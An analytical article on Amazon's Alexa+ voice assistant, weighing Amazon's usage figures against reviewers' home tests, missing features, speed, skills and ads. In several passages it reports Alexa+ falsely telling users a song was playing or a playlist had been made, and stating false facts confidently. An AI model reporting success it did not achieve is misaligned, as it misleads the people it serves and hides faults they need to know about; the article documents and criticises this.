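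These effects multiply, so none has to be large to matter. If retries, follow-up questions and novelty each raised the count by 26%, together they would double it. These figures are invented, and 26% is probably high. A more cautious 10% each would raise the count by about 33%, leaving most of a doubling unexplained.

### Purchases, music and the case for Amazon

Amazon's better evidence comes from activities that produce a result, such as purchases. If the number of completed purchases tripled, as Amazon reports, retries can't explain the increase, because a failed attempt doesn't create an order. Self-selection and novelty still could, and purchases may have started from a very low level, but this figure is much closer to a count of finished tasks than "talking" is.

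Music is similar if use is measured in time. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020), a paper on conversational assistants, suggests adapting dwell time, meaning how long a person stays with a result, to judge whether music requests went well. If Alexa+ plays the wrong song and the customer stops it after ten seconds, the mistake adds only ten seconds to streaming time but a whole stream to a count of streams. Rausch spoke of streaming time and Perez of streams. Rausch's measure is more convincing because it would be hard for errors to produce a 25% increase in listening time.

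The smart-home figure is less reliable because "interactions" with a lamp might include failed commands. On Fire TV, customers choose the top recommendation over 40% more often, which could reflect shorter lists as well as better recommendations. PPC Land's *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (2026) notes that the assistant replaces a grid of titles with a spoken list of two or three. If customers chose at random, cutting a list from five titles to three would raise the share who pick the first from 20% to 33%, an increase of two-thirds, even if the recommendations were no better. Amazon hasn't said whether its lists got shorter.

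Revenue also rose in the Bing experiment, so commercial activity can increase even when quality drops. But the extra revenue came from people clicking on ads while looking for something else. Completing an order is a more deliberate decision than clicking on an ad, so Amazon's purchase figure is harder to dismiss on the same grounds.

Many of the complaints about Alexa+ concern slow replies, and slowness should reduce use. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. Delays on the chatbot companies' servers made some answers arrive later than others of the same length from the same model. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of a little over 20%. The paper also found an effect in the same direction in 4.4 million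 ChatGPT replies. These were typed chats, and people using a voice assistant at home are presumably less patient. If Alexa+ is slower than the original Alexa, its use has grown despite the delays.

Failures can also drive people away. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023), people often stopped using a voice assistant for a particular task after it failed, then returned once they trusted it again. Kohavi and colleagues describe another bug that gave people a really bad experience, and three months later their behaviour still hadn't fully returned to normal. So although retries raise the count within minutes, lost trust lowers it over the following weeks. Use of an assistant that failed constantly would therefore be unlikely to stay doubled for most of a year, especially among people who could still go back to the original Alexa.

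### How use relates to satisfaction

Research on other assistants gives no simple way to infer satisfaction from use. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study of people's everyday chatbot use, failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns and successful ones 3.12. The medians were four and two, so a few very long conversations don't explain the gap. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) similarly found that long exchanges with programmers typically meant the first answer had missed what the person needed.

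Both studies include a lot of work with a definite end point, such as fixing a piece of code. Switching on a light also has one, and should ideally take a single turn. Open-ended conversations have no such end point. *MemUse* (2026) analysed 1,270 rated sessions from 29 people who talked to an assistant over a long period. Satisfaction was higher when replies were longer and when a session picked up topics from earlier ones. That supports Amazon's emphasis on conversations that continue over several days, but long replies lowered satisfaction when they ignored the earlier topic the person had raised.

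How often people return may be a better sign that an assistant is useful than how much they say to it. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) found that the number of active days, sessions and minutes spent with a mental-health chatbot predicted improvement more consistently than the number of messages. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion for 14 days. They came back about as often throughout, but their opening descriptions got about 3% shorter each day. Their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, so a word count would have shown a decline while people were finding it more helpful. Emotional support is very different from setting a kitchen timer, but in both cases people can learn to get what they want with less effort.

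Amazon can measure satisfaction more directly. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019), a paper on improving Alexa, gives the example of a customer whose request for the band Imagine Dragons comes out as "play maj and dragons". Some customers then give up, while others repeat the request more clearly, and software can look for these patterns in the logs. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* lists signs of dissatisfaction that include rephrased requests, interruptions, abandoned conversations and openings such as "I said".

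*Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020) describes a system in which Alexa occasionally asked customers for feedback after an exchange. A model trained on their answers predicted satisfaction with the other exchanges. If Amazon still runs something similar, it could report the share of requests that satisfied customers on each assistant and how often customers had to repeat themselves. Its public statements about Alexa+ in 2026 include the growth in conversations but neither of these figures.

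## How well it carries out requests in reviewers' tests

Amazon doesn't publish how often Alexa+ does what people ask, so the best public evidence comes from reviewers who tried it at home. David Pogue, who has reviewed technology for decades, came closest to measuring it in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*. He gave Alexa+ 135 tasks in the summer of 2026, and it got about half of them right.

### Pogue's 135 tasks

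Amazon lent Pogue a new Echo Show with an 11-inch screen. Pogue connected it to thermostats, Ring doorbell cameras, Sonos speakers and a Sony television, and linked accounts including iCloud, Gmail, Uber and the food-delivery service Grubhub. Many of the tasks came from Amazon's own list of more than 50 things to try with Alexa+. Pogue posted a video of the session, so anyone can check how Alexa+ handled a request. These are the main results from the written review.

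| Area | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | Finding a train that reaches New York by 11:30; the number of cases in a parasite outbreak | Whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 feet away (the answer was "walk"); an actor's earlier films |
| Calendar | Reading out Monday's events; moving a meeting to another day | Nothing reported |
| Outside services | An Uber to Grand Central Terminal | A Grubhub order that got stuck on the choice of delivery service |
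| Music | Particular songs and bands, after Pogue re-entered his Spotify details | The same requests before that; a playlist of Broadway opening numbers; a made-to-order birthday song |
| Ring cameras | A chime and live picture when someone rings the bell | Video of a delivery; the front-door view on request (a blank screen) |
| Video | Starting a film on Prime Video | A lesson on bicycle valves; playing a warm-up video |
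| Shopping | Nothing reported | The price of a laptop; gift ideas for a son turning 21 |
| Thermostats | Reading a room's temperature | Changing it |
| Podcasts | Nothing reported | Creating an episode on a chosen subject, in four attempts on different days |

The shopping results are the most surprising, since Amazon runs the store. When Pogue asked for the price of a MacBook Neo, Alexa+ said $639 while the screen showed $696. It acknowledged the mismatch but didn't explain it. When asked for gift ideas for a son who liked video games and soccer, Alexa+ brought up presents for women.

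At least one of Amazon's suggestions, sending Alexa+ a photo of a concert poster and having it text a friend, couldn't have worked when Pogue tried the assistant. Alexa+ couldn't send texts then, although Amazon had used texting a friend as an example of what it could do. Pogue heard that the feature was coming soon.

The 50% score is rough, and an ordinary household might do better. With 135 tasks, chance gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, but the choice of tasks matters more. Amazon's list shows off new abilities, but most owners mainly want music, timers and lights, and Pogue doesn't report how Alexa+ did with timers or lights. One fault could also cause several failures. Requests for particular songs failed until Pogue fixed a single account link. If that link caused ten of the failures (Pogue doesn't say how many it caused), fixing it first would have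 raised the score from 50% to about 57%.

In other ways, the test favored Alexa+. Pogue used new hardware from the manufacturer and made requests that Amazon had suggested to customers. He also spent hours tracing the music fault, which few owners would do.

Pogue sent Amazon a list of the problems and let its engineers review the full record of his exchanges with Alexa+. Amazon replied that his account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having", and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs and was investigating others. Amazon can see whether Pogue's experience was unusual, but it gave no success rate for other users and instead said that customers were interacting with Alexa+ "more and more" and sending increasingly positive feedback. The fixes are more informative because they imply that at least several of the faults lay in Amazon's software and not in Pogue's home.

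### Why Alexa+ couldn't play "Take Five"

Pogue asked for "Take Five" by Dave Brubeck and got "'Round Midnight" by the Wes Montgomery Trio. When he objected, Alexa+ said "Take Five" was now playing, but put on "Night Lights" by the Gerry Mulligan Sextet. He objected again, and it said it was playing the song on Amazon Music, but 23 seconds of silence followed. Pogue asked whether it had crashed, and it replied that the song should be playing. It didn't offer to check until he said he couldn't hear anything, and then it said something had gone wrong.

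Pogue eventually worked out that the problem occurred because Alexa+ was treating his Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't allow requests for individual songs. Songs played normally after he removed his Spotify details and entered them again.

Most steps of the request seem to have gone well. Alexa+ repeated the title and artist correctly, so speech recognition had worked. Music came on, so the language model had evidently chosen the music tools. The trouble started when the system called Spotify, which wouldn't play a chosen song on what looked like a free account and presumably played other jazz instead. Alexa+ then described the song Pogue had requested rather than what was playing. Telling him that he needed a paid account would have saved him hours.

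It is harder to say why the reply was wrong. Spotify's response may have confirmed only that playback had started, or it may have included the track's title and the model didn't use it. When Alexa+ turns on a lamp, the lamp maker's system should report the state of the bulb, which the model can then check. For music, Alexa+ could compare the track that is playing with the one the customer requested, but this would make the reply slower, perhaps by adding another pass through the language model.

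The free Spotify account also doesn't fully explain the failures, because Alexa+ said the third attempt was on Amazon Music, where the type of Spotify account shouldn't matter. Either Amazon Music failed for a different reason or Alexa+ named the wrong service.

A year earlier, Del Rey (2025) described much the same false report in *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*. Alexa+ told him that Spotify was playing when it wasn't. Music did play if he specified the Echo Show in front of him, and an Amazon spokesperson suggested changing the default device for Spotify, so the cause was probably the choice of speaker, not the type of account. Since two different faults produced the same false reply, fixing either one wouldn't stop Alexa+ from reporting success when another fault occurs.

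Pogue spoke to Alexa+ five times in this exchange and never heard "Take Five". Amazon promotes Alexa+ as able to find a song from a loose description, such as a popular recent one by Doja Cat, and it may well be good at this, since identifying the song wasn't the problem here. If Amazon counts each turn as an interaction, this failed request added five to its usage figures.

### Where other requests went wrong

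Some requests fail because Alexa+ mishears them. While Pogue was looking for a plumber, it asked how soon he needed one and showed four possible answers on the screen. He said one of them, "ASAP", and it replied that it was Alexa, not Shaq. Pogue guessed that it had heard "Hey Shaq". Matching what he said against those four answers would probably have prevented the mistake.

Alexa+ may act on words meant for someone else. Bernhard Rotter tested it in Austria for Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?*, published in June 2026. He set a timer while cooking and kept talking with his parents. Alexa+ was apparently still listening after its reply and took part of the conversation as an instruction to cancel the timer. Rotter didn't find out until later.

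*Amazon Echo Studio 2025 Speaker Review*, from the product-testing site RTINGS, found that the speaker recognised commands extremely well even in noisy surroundings, so microphones are probably not the cause of failed requests, at least on recent speakers. RTINGS couldn't install Alexa+ and used the original Alexa, so its result covers the hardware but not the new software.

In other cases Alexa+ understands the words but uses its tools incorrectly. When Pogue asked for a video about Presta valves, a common type of bicycle tyre valve, it returned three videos about the war in Iran. When he challenged one of the later results, Alexa+ correctly said that it was about the Strait of Hormuz and not bicycle valves. The language model could tell the two subjects apart, so the fault more likely lay in the search or in how Alexa+ used it.

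Alexa+ can also send a tool the wrong details. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), a mostly favourable review, describes an attempt to order an Uber in which Alexa+ got both the pick-up address and the destination wrong. The reviewer, Daniel Wroclawski, wondered if he had entered his home address incorrectly, but Alexa+ gave the correct address when he asked for it, so it had the information and didn't use it in the order.

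Account links also failed for services other than Spotify. Alexa+ often told Pogue that he needed a subscription to Ring or to Audible, the audiobook service, when he already paid for both. Amazon owns Ring and Audible, so it can't blame an outside partner. But these failures may never affect a household whose accounts link correctly, so of the problems Pogue had, they best fit Amazon's claim that his experience was unusual.

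When Alexa+ falsely reports that it has completed a request, its other faults become harder to fix because the customer doesn't learn what went wrong. After Pogue complained about the Broadway playlist, Alexa+ said it had made a new one of real opening numbers, then played the finale of *Company*. Pogue found that Alexa+ can create playlists only on Amazon Music, and he was using Spotify. Alexa+ also told him to find his command history using buttons that don't exist in the app.

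Alexa+ can also understate its abilities. TechRadar's *I've spent a week with Alexa+ early access* reports that during the trial programme Alexa+ said it couldn't work with Google Home devices, but the reviewer then connected several Google Nest thermostats and cameras. The original Alexa was more limited, but it usually said so when it couldn't answer a question. Rotter asked whether that stock apology was sometimes better than a confident wrong answer.

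### Factual accuracy

Before Amazon released Alexa+, Rohit Prasad told the *Financial Times* that hallucinations, or false statements that a language model presents as fact, "have to be close to zero". Futurism repeated the remark in an article about the assistant's poor early reviews, and reviewers have kept finding hallucinations since the general launch. In Pogue's test, Alexa+ listed four titles as featuring Ryan Gosling, including *Mamma Mia* and *Outlander*, but he was in none of them. In Rotter's, it gave the depth of Lake Neufeld in Austria as only a few metres, when the lake is 24 metres deep.

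Reviewers found similar errors in 2025. The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025) reprints Kevin Roose's review for *The New York Times*. Roose asked Alexa+ to find the box grater recommended by Wirecutter, the *Times*'s product-review site, and add it to his Amazon cart. It named the wrong grater, which Roose noticed just before buying. Such a mistake is more serious when the assistant can also place orders. Wroclawski caught Alexa+ giving the wrong day for a snowstorm.

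Reviewers happened to notice these errors, so the errors don't show how often Alexa+ makes mistakes. Rotter spotted the lake error only because he knew people dive there. When he typed the question into the Alexa app to screenshot the mistake, he got the correct answer every time. A reviewer who asks each question once can therefore miss an error that another customer will get, or record one that rarely happens.

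Answering general questions is still one of the better-reviewed parts of Alexa+. Pogue counted this as good news, and Wroclawski rated Alexa+ as equal to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for general knowledge. Roose, however, thought it lagged behind ChatGPT's voice mode, and Del Rey found its conversation fluent but no better than that of its rivals. In January, Volvoikar (2026), in *Alexa.com Is Here. Should You Actually Use It Instead of ChatGPT?*, reported a colleague's quick comparison of Alexa.com and ChatGPT, with mixed but mostly positive results for Amazon's site.

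Tom's Guide's *I tested Gemini vs. Alexa+ with the same 5 prompts* preferred Gemini's funny story and its plan for a nervous AI beginner. It called Alexa+'s story safe and predictable, and its plan reassuring. These judgements about writing have little bearing on whether an Echo will correctly carry out a command such as turning off a particular lamp.

### Smart-home control

Wroclawski praised smart-home control most. He has more than 70 connected devices and had been moving them away from Alexa because the original assistant had become less reliable. After Alexa+ arrived in October 2025, he no longer had to remember exact names. When he said "Turn on the light over the sink," Alexa+ lit the correct lamp, and when he remarked that the bathroom was damp, it started the exhaust fan. He could also ask it to adjust lights, heating and blinds in one sentence.

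Routines also became easier to make. Wroclawski asked for the garden lights to come on if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night, and Alexa+ set this up for every night between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. He stopped moving his devices to other systems and began talking to his Echo speakers much more often because he liked the new version better.

Other reviewers liked the same abilities. Tom's Guide's *I've been using Alexa+ for 3 months*, from autumn 2025, reports that Alexa+ understood "make it a little darker" as a follow-up about the lights. It also understood the reviewer's four-year-old, who has a speech delay, and Wroclawski had similar success with his five-year-old. Satisfied users quoted in TechRadar's *We're definitely beta testing this technology* repeatedly mentioned smart-home control.

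TechRadar's reviewer had an outdoor bulb that for years kept dropping to 5% brightness and turning amber. Alexa+ talked him through a new routine that fixed it. He also got live Ring video on the screen easily. But when he asked to see the front and back cameras together, the request worked only if he called the back one by its exact name, "Outdoor", which a language model should have made unnecessary.

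Siegler's *Grading Alexa+ on a Curve* quotes a September 2025 review from The Verge in which Alexa+ handled a simple timed command less reliably than the original Alexa. The reviewer could tell the original Alexa "Turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes" and it would do so. Alexa+ sometimes said it had to create a routine, which then didn't run. At other times it agreed and turned the fan on, but never turned it off. The reviewer tried a dozen times without getting a consistent result. Yet the same reviewer had Alexa+ suggest, build, adjust and test several new routines within minutes.

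The results also varied by device. Alexa+ could read Pogue's thermostats but not adjust them. For weeks it didn't recognise Wroclawski's motorised kitchen curtain, which Apple's Siri controlled easily, and then one day it did. Alexa+ seems to be better than the original Alexa at working out which device a person means and at building routines. Whether the device then responds properly depends more on what the household owns, so careful reviewers who own different devices can reach opposite verdicts that are both accurate.

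Reviewers' opinions also depend on what they want from the assistant. In Germany, Martin Thalberg switched Alexa+ off after a week, as he wrote in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026). He had used the original Alexa for lights, timers, alarms, the shopping list and radio, and complained that Amazon had spoiled exactly what used to work. Wilmot, who tried Alexa+ in Britain, was more positive in *I've been using Alexa+ for two weeks* and thought it worked better the more you used and adjusted it.

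### Response times

Slow replies were a problem long before customers had Alexa+. Rausch told Roose that in an early internal demonstration, Alexa+ took more than 30 seconds to play a song. He called the delay "excruciating" and said it led the team to rethink its approach.

The version that reviewers got in 2025 was quicker but still slow. According to the review that Siegler quotes, some requests took up to 15 seconds, and the weather or a song could take more than ten. Lights and thermostats responded fast enough, which the reviewer assumed was because Alexa+ controlled them through local connections over Matter, a common smart-home standard. A local connection would only speed up sending the command to the device, so Amazon was probably processing those requests faster as well. In June 2025 TechRadar also noted long waits for film recommendations and for a summary of a baseball game.

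Complaints about speed continued after the US launch. In Italy, where Alexa+ was still in Early Access, Moauro (2026) called speed its weak point in *Alexa+ alla prova*. Rotter found that even simple instructions took noticeably longer than before, at least on older devices, but he put the wait at only a few seconds. That is much shorter than 15 seconds, though he used different devices in another country. A few seconds would still bother someone who expects a light to come on almost at once.

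Neither Rotter nor Pogue timed the same requests on both assistants. Pogue hardly mentions slow replies, and his 23 seconds of silence came from a song that never started. He was using a new Echo Show, and Amazon says its newest devices are better suited to Alexa+. Readers who commented on Rotter's article agreed that the newest devices were faster. Roepel's *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus* (November 2026) cited users who found that Alexa+ struggled on older devices. Siegler had doubted that hardware was the main problem, and Pogue's results partly support him, because a new device didn't prevent wrong songs, blank screens or failed bookings.

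### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 tests

Alexa+ has improved most clearly in the number of outside services it can use. Amazon presents booking a table and ordering an Uber as everyday uses. In July 2025, Alexa+ couldn't book the sushi restaurant Del Rey wanted because the restaurant didn't use OpenTable, the only reservation service Alexa+ worked with at the time. That autumn, it told the Tom's Guide reviewer that it couldn't yet repeat a takeaway order from the month before, and Consumer Reports listed Grubhub among the services still to come.

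By the summer of 2026, Amazon had added voice ordering through Grubhub, which Pogue called amazing. But during one order, he had to tell Alexa+ four times whether to use Grubhub or Uber Eats. Twice it said it would use Grubhub but didn't move on. Uber worked for Del Rey in 2025 and for Pogue in 2026, so the wrong addresses Wroclawski got may have been a temporary fault.

Basic timekeeping has improved less. In August 2025, Roose asked Alexa+ to cancel an alarm, a request he had made to the original Alexa hundreds of times, and it ignored the request. It did set three kitchen timers from a single request, which he considered an advance. In 2026, Rotter lost a timer because Alexa+ overheard a conversation. In *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*, Hood (2026) reported that some users' reminders had the wrong date or time and advised checking them in the app.

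Some of the oddest early failures don't appear in later reviews. One reviewer, quoted by Tom's Guide during the trial period, asked about the weather and got a song by the rapper Pitbull. When Roose tested Alexa+, it got stuck in a loop, repeating that its wires had got crossed. But reviewers tried different things in different homes, so the lack of later complaints is only weak evidence that Amazon has fixed these faults.

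Roose went back to the original Alexa in 2025 but expected Amazon to fix many of the flaws in Alexa+. Rausch had told him there were "some edges to sand". Pogue was harsher a year later, perhaps because Amazon no longer called Alexa+ a trial, and perhaps because it had more features that could fail. Later writers have been more favourable, but on less evidence. In July 2026, Hood judged Alexa+ worth paying for, based mainly on users' reports. In November, Roepel preferred Gemini for its wider range of devices and its free version, but described no test of either assistant. The most detailed favourable review, by Wroclawski, dates from before the general launch.

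## Features that changed or went missing

Some requests fail because Amazon hasn't given Alexa+ a function that the original Alexa had, such as reading Kindle books aloud. Repeating such a request won't help, although it may when the cause is a bug. Owners' complaints mix these lost functions with functions that work differently on Alexa+, functions that Amazon promised for Alexa+ and delivered late, and functions that Amazon removed from older speakers for other reasons. The table sorts the main cases.

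| Kind of change | Case | Original Alexa | Alexa+ | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Reading Kindle books aloud | Available | Not available | Still missing in May 2026 |
| Missing for some owners | Skills from other companies | Customers open them by name | Some work, some fail | Companies can rebuild them for Alexa+ |
| Different | "Turn off this light in 10 minutes" | A direct command | May become an attempt to create a routine | Still a complaint in June 2026 |
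| Different | Listening for a follow-up after each reply | Optional | On from the start | Owners can turn it off |
| Late | Chat on the web | None | Missing when Early Access began | Open to all Early Access customers from January 2026 |
| Removed from older speakers | Voice control of the AUX input | Available until October 2026 | No sign that Alexa+ keeps it | Still gone on 1 November 2026 |

### Reading Kindle books aloud

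The original Alexa gained this function in January 2016, as Statt reported in *Amazon’s Alexa can now narrate Kindle books through the Echo*. Listeners could ask for a title, jump between chapters or by a set amount of time, change the reading speed and set a timer to stop the reading. It worked with books that people had bought from the Kindle store, borrowed through Kindle Unlimited or Prime Reading, or received through a shared family library, according to Amazon's *Which Books Can Alexa Read with Kindle Assistive Reader?*

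Alexa+ can't read Kindle books aloud, according to a note in Amazon's *Use Alexa to Read Your Kindle Books*. The note was still there in May 2026, and Amazon gave no reason there and no date for the function's return. Amazon also says there that it designed the function for customers with disabilities, so the loss probably matters most to them.

Blind users noticed early that Alexa+ could not read Kindle books aloud. *Alexa Plus* (Kyler G, 2025) is a discussion on AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, that ran until March 2026. One member, Brian, joined Alexa+ through the phone app in November 2025 and little more than an hour later was recommending the original Alexa to anyone who wanted Kindle reading back. In March, Brian wrote that the feature was still missing, but hoped it would return because Amazon kept adding other services.

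There are partial substitutes. The Kindle app can read books aloud on phones, tablets and Macs in the device's own synthetic voice, according to Amazon's *How to Use the Assistive Reader in Kindle Apps*. Kyler G reported that an Alexa skill called My Talking Books still works on Alexa+, though its voice controls can be awkward. The skill plays recordings from the National Library Service, the US government's library for people who can't read ordinary print. It requires registration and doesn't give access to the Kindle books a person already owns. Another member, Holger Fiallo, links a phone to an Echo and plays library books through the speaker.

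All but the library skill involve handling a phone or computer, which some Echo owners want to avoid. According to the notes for an episode of Blind Level Tech, a podcast on technology for blind people, smart speakers are especially useful to blind and low-vision users, older people and anyone uncomfortable with smartphones. A household could also keep one Echo that is incompatible with Alexa+, since it should still read Kindle books even if every other speaker has moved to Alexa+.

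Kindle reading was the only thing Missy Hoppe, another AppleVis member, tried on Alexa+ that didn't work. Hoppe otherwise found Alexa+ phenomenal and its new voices clearer and easier to hear. Kyler G had Alexa+ draft an email to a vocational counsellor and send it through Gmail without touching a phone. That may be worth more to a blind person than to a sighted one, who can type the same email fairly quickly.

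These users had also worried about getting access. Amazon first released Alexa+ on Echo Shows. Double Tap, a show for blind and low-vision listeners, reported in *Amazon Alexa+ Unveiled* that many of them preferred speakers without a screen because VoiceView, the Echo Show's screen reader, was buggy. The access problem was temporary, since AppleVis members had Alexa+ on their Echo Dots by August 2025. Double Tap's *Alexa Plus, Robot Vacuums & Braille* later featured a favourable letter from a listener named Kyler. He is probably the same Kyler mentioned earlier, so his letter shouldn't count as a second opinion.

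### Skills from other companies

The original Alexa had about 160,000 skills as Amazon prepared to launch Alexa+. Lowpass' *Amazon’s Alexa+ plans worry voice developers*, published in March 2025, reported that many lesser-known skills would probably be missing from the new assistant. Amazon told Lowpass that it would support "the vast majority of original Alexa skills that customers use" from the start. If customers use only a small fraction of the 160,000, Amazon could keep that promise and still drop most of the catalogue.

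How a company built its skill affected how easily it fit into Alexa+. Amazon had long given developers ready-made kits for certain common categories, including music. *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025) explains that Amazon rebuilt these kits around generative AI but kept the same developer interfaces, so that many existing services would carry over. Skills with their own vocabulary, which a customer has to open by name, were harder to fit into a system in which a language model chooses the tool.

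Some companies told customers that their skills didn't work at all with Alexa+. Skylight, which makes digital family calendars, has a skill for adding items to its lists by voice. It says on its help page that Alexa skills are incompatible with Alexa+ and that customers must go back to the original Alexa to use the Skylight skill. Aiir, which runs skills for radio stations, gives them similar advice in *Skills on Alexa+* and quotes Amazon's warning that "not all features/Skills will be compatible or work properly".

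Skylight's statement is too broad. Amazon's *Access Your Skills with Alexa+* explains how to find a customer's "Original Alexa Skills" in the Alexa+ Store, a section of the phone app, and AppleVis members were using several of them in 2025. Kyler G found that adding the word "skill" to a request made a big difference. "Alexa, ask ACB Media skill to play ACB Media 10" started a radio channel from the American Council of the Blind, although the council had warned of problems. A member of the AppleVis editorial team tried this and reported that it worked.

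The extra word presumably makes the language model pass the request to the named skill instead of handling it itself. Skylight's skill would be particularly easy to bypass because Alexa has its own shopping list and can add milk to that instead. If this is right, some skills that seem to be missing are only hard to reach. Even so, owners again have to memorise set phrases, which Alexa+ was supposed to make unnecessary.

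The trick may not help everyone. Brooke, also on AppleVis, couldn't get Alexa+ to play the right station on SiriusXM, a satellite and internet radio service. Brooke disabled and re-enabled the skill, then went back to the original Alexa, where it worked again. Hoppe's skills mostly worked, but a daily puzzle became less reliable. Skylight and Aiir both tell customers to leave Alexa+ with the phrase for ending Early Access, so their advice may date from the trial programme and understate what works now.

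Losing a smart-home skill can disconnect a whole set of devices. In autumn 2025, BILJ described this threat in *ISY skill will soon no longer work at all on Alexa+*. BILJ controlled devices through an ISY, a home-automation controller made by Universal Devices. Alexa+ carried out each command but then warned that the skill hadn't "upgraded to support the latest version of Alexa" and that the device would stop working with Alexa on 4 November. It is unclear whether Amazon enforced the deadline. Only the skill's developer could make the upgrade, so BILJ's options were to wait or go back to the original Alexa.

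In July 2026, Amazon gave companies new ways to connect their services to Alexa+ (*Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences*, 2026). Digital Trends reported that Amazon also adopted the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A company that has already built such a connection for another assistant should have less work. But someone who wrote a small skill years ago and no longer maintains it has little reason to rebuild it. One person Lowpass interviewed expected Amazon to let the old skills "wither away".

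The July changes also included a kit that lets device makers offer all of a product's functions through Alexa+, which would spare owners from searching through menus in the maker's app. In Digital Trends' example, a customer says that a football shirt needs a deep clean in cold water only, and Alexa+ picks the washing-machine cycle. The first brands included Bosch, Whirlpool and iRobot. Tangermann reports in *Amazon’s New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess* that, a year earlier, Alexa+ had told The Verge's reviewer it couldn't make coffee, even though her Bosch coffee maker was connected to it. The new kit could fix such failures if the maker adopts it for that product.

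### Accounts and devices that can't have Alexa+

Alexa+ works only with personal Amazon accounts, not business or enterprise ones, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements*. A small office that set up its Echo under a business account therefore keeps the original Alexa unless it resets the speaker to its factory settings and registers it to someone's personal account. Customers must also set their device to a supported language, and Amazon's FAQs list only English. That limit presumably applies only to the United States, since reviewers have tested Alexa+ in Italy and Germany.

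The oldest devices, such as the first two generations of the Echo, never receive Alexa+, so their owners don't lose any functions to it. But the original Alexa may not keep working as well on them. In 2026, Android Authority reported that several owners of first-generation Echos had begun complaining within a couple of days of each other. Their speakers, which had gone years without regular software updates, responded very slowly or not at all, and some failed to understand commands that had worked before. The similar timing points to a shared cause rather than worn-out speakers, but nothing in the reports connects it with Alexa+.

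### Routines, delayed commands and alarms

Alexa+ clearly does more with routines. Users can create them by voice, a feature that Amazon promotes in *General Questions about Alexa+* and that reviewers liked. But the same feature seems to interfere with simple delayed commands. *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* (Trock, 2026) describes a Reddit user who asked for a light to turn off in ten minutes. Alexa+ kept creating a one-time routine and asking for confirmation, and never scheduled the action.

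The Verge's reviewer had much the same trouble with a bathroom fan in 2025, so the fault, or one like it, seems to have lasted at least nine months. The original Alexa treated a delay as part of the command, but Alexa+ apparently has to build a small automation first, which adds a step and a question. Amazon doesn't describe this as a change on its general help page, and it is probably an unintended result of the new design.

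Amazon hasn't withdrawn alarms either, and its FAQs mention them among the functions for which it keeps customers' data. But Tangermann reports that Kevin Roose, whose request to cancel an alarm got no response, said in 2025 that Alexa+ had lost the "ability to reliably set and cancel alarms". Hoppe, who used Alexa+ mainly for a morning alarm and a few daily reminders, was delighted with it in the same month that Roose complained. Neither account shows how common the fault was, or whether Amazon has since fixed it.

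### Voices, tone and follow-up questions

Alexa+ also sounds different. Hoppe counted eight new voices, four feminine and four masculine. Fiallo missed the old voice, so Kyler G suggested one of the new ones, "Feminine 2", describing it as an upgraded version of the original. Fiallo tried it, disliked it, and wanted "my old lady back." People can grow attached to a voice they have heard every day for years, and a close imitation may irritate them more than a completely new voice.

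Alexa+ also has a more forward personality. Amazon designed it to adapt its tone and wording to the request, so it can sound excited when a customer's favourite team wins and sympathetic when it loses. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*, from early 2026, lists the style of the new voices among the common complaints and quotes a Reddit user who didn't want "an assistant with attitude".

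Alexa+ gives longer replies partly because a language model composes each one and can always add something. BILJ's speaker, for example, followed every successful command with the same warning about the skill. Such a warning is useful once, but even an owner who wanted to know about the deadline would probably not want to hear it after every command.

The other change is when the speaker listens. With Follow Up Mode on, an Echo keeps listening after it replies, so the customer can make another request without repeating the wake word. On compatible devices, the customer can also interrupt. The setting is optional, but Amazon turns it on for compatible Echo devices and the Alexa app when a customer joins Alexa+. Follow Up Mode makes conversation much more natural, but the speaker can also act on words meant for someone else in the room, as Bernhard Rotter found when Alexa+ cancelled a cooking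 timer.

Owners can undo some of these changes. They can turn off Follow Up Mode, so that they must again say the wake word before each request. They can also choose among the voices and use different ones on different speakers. Hoppe gave three Echo Dots one voice and the wake word "Alexa", and another three a different voice and the wake word "Ziggy". These settings don't restore the original voice that Fiallo missed.

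### Advertising and shopping prompts

Some owners complain about ordinary adverts, especially on Echo Shows, and others complain that Alexa+ promotes Amazon's services in its replies. TechRadar's round-up lists "too many ads" as an objection to the upgrade. *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* (Schmid, 2026) also lists intrusive advertisements, but as a reason for giving up Alexa devices in general.

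Amazon acknowledges that some experiences contain adverts, such as streaming music and watching news videos on an Echo Show. Some of these adverts are based on what a customer does with Alexa. A person who asks for recipe ideas, for example, might later see or hear an advert for cooking utensils. Customers can turn off this targeting, but they will still get adverts that aren't based on their interests. The setting doesn't cover adverts in Amazon Music or on Fire TV, even when a customer uses Alexa to operate them.

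Ordinary adverts almost certainly didn't arrive with Alexa+, because Amazon's examples don't depend on a language model and it describes the rules for Alexa as a whole. Owners of the original Alexa had related annoyances too. Khomus, on AppleVis, complained in November 2025 that devices still running the original kept prompting users to join Alexa+. For another member, Winter Roses, the original Alexa in the phone app misheard book titles and added unwanted free books to the account. Winter Roses was glad to have purchasing turned off.

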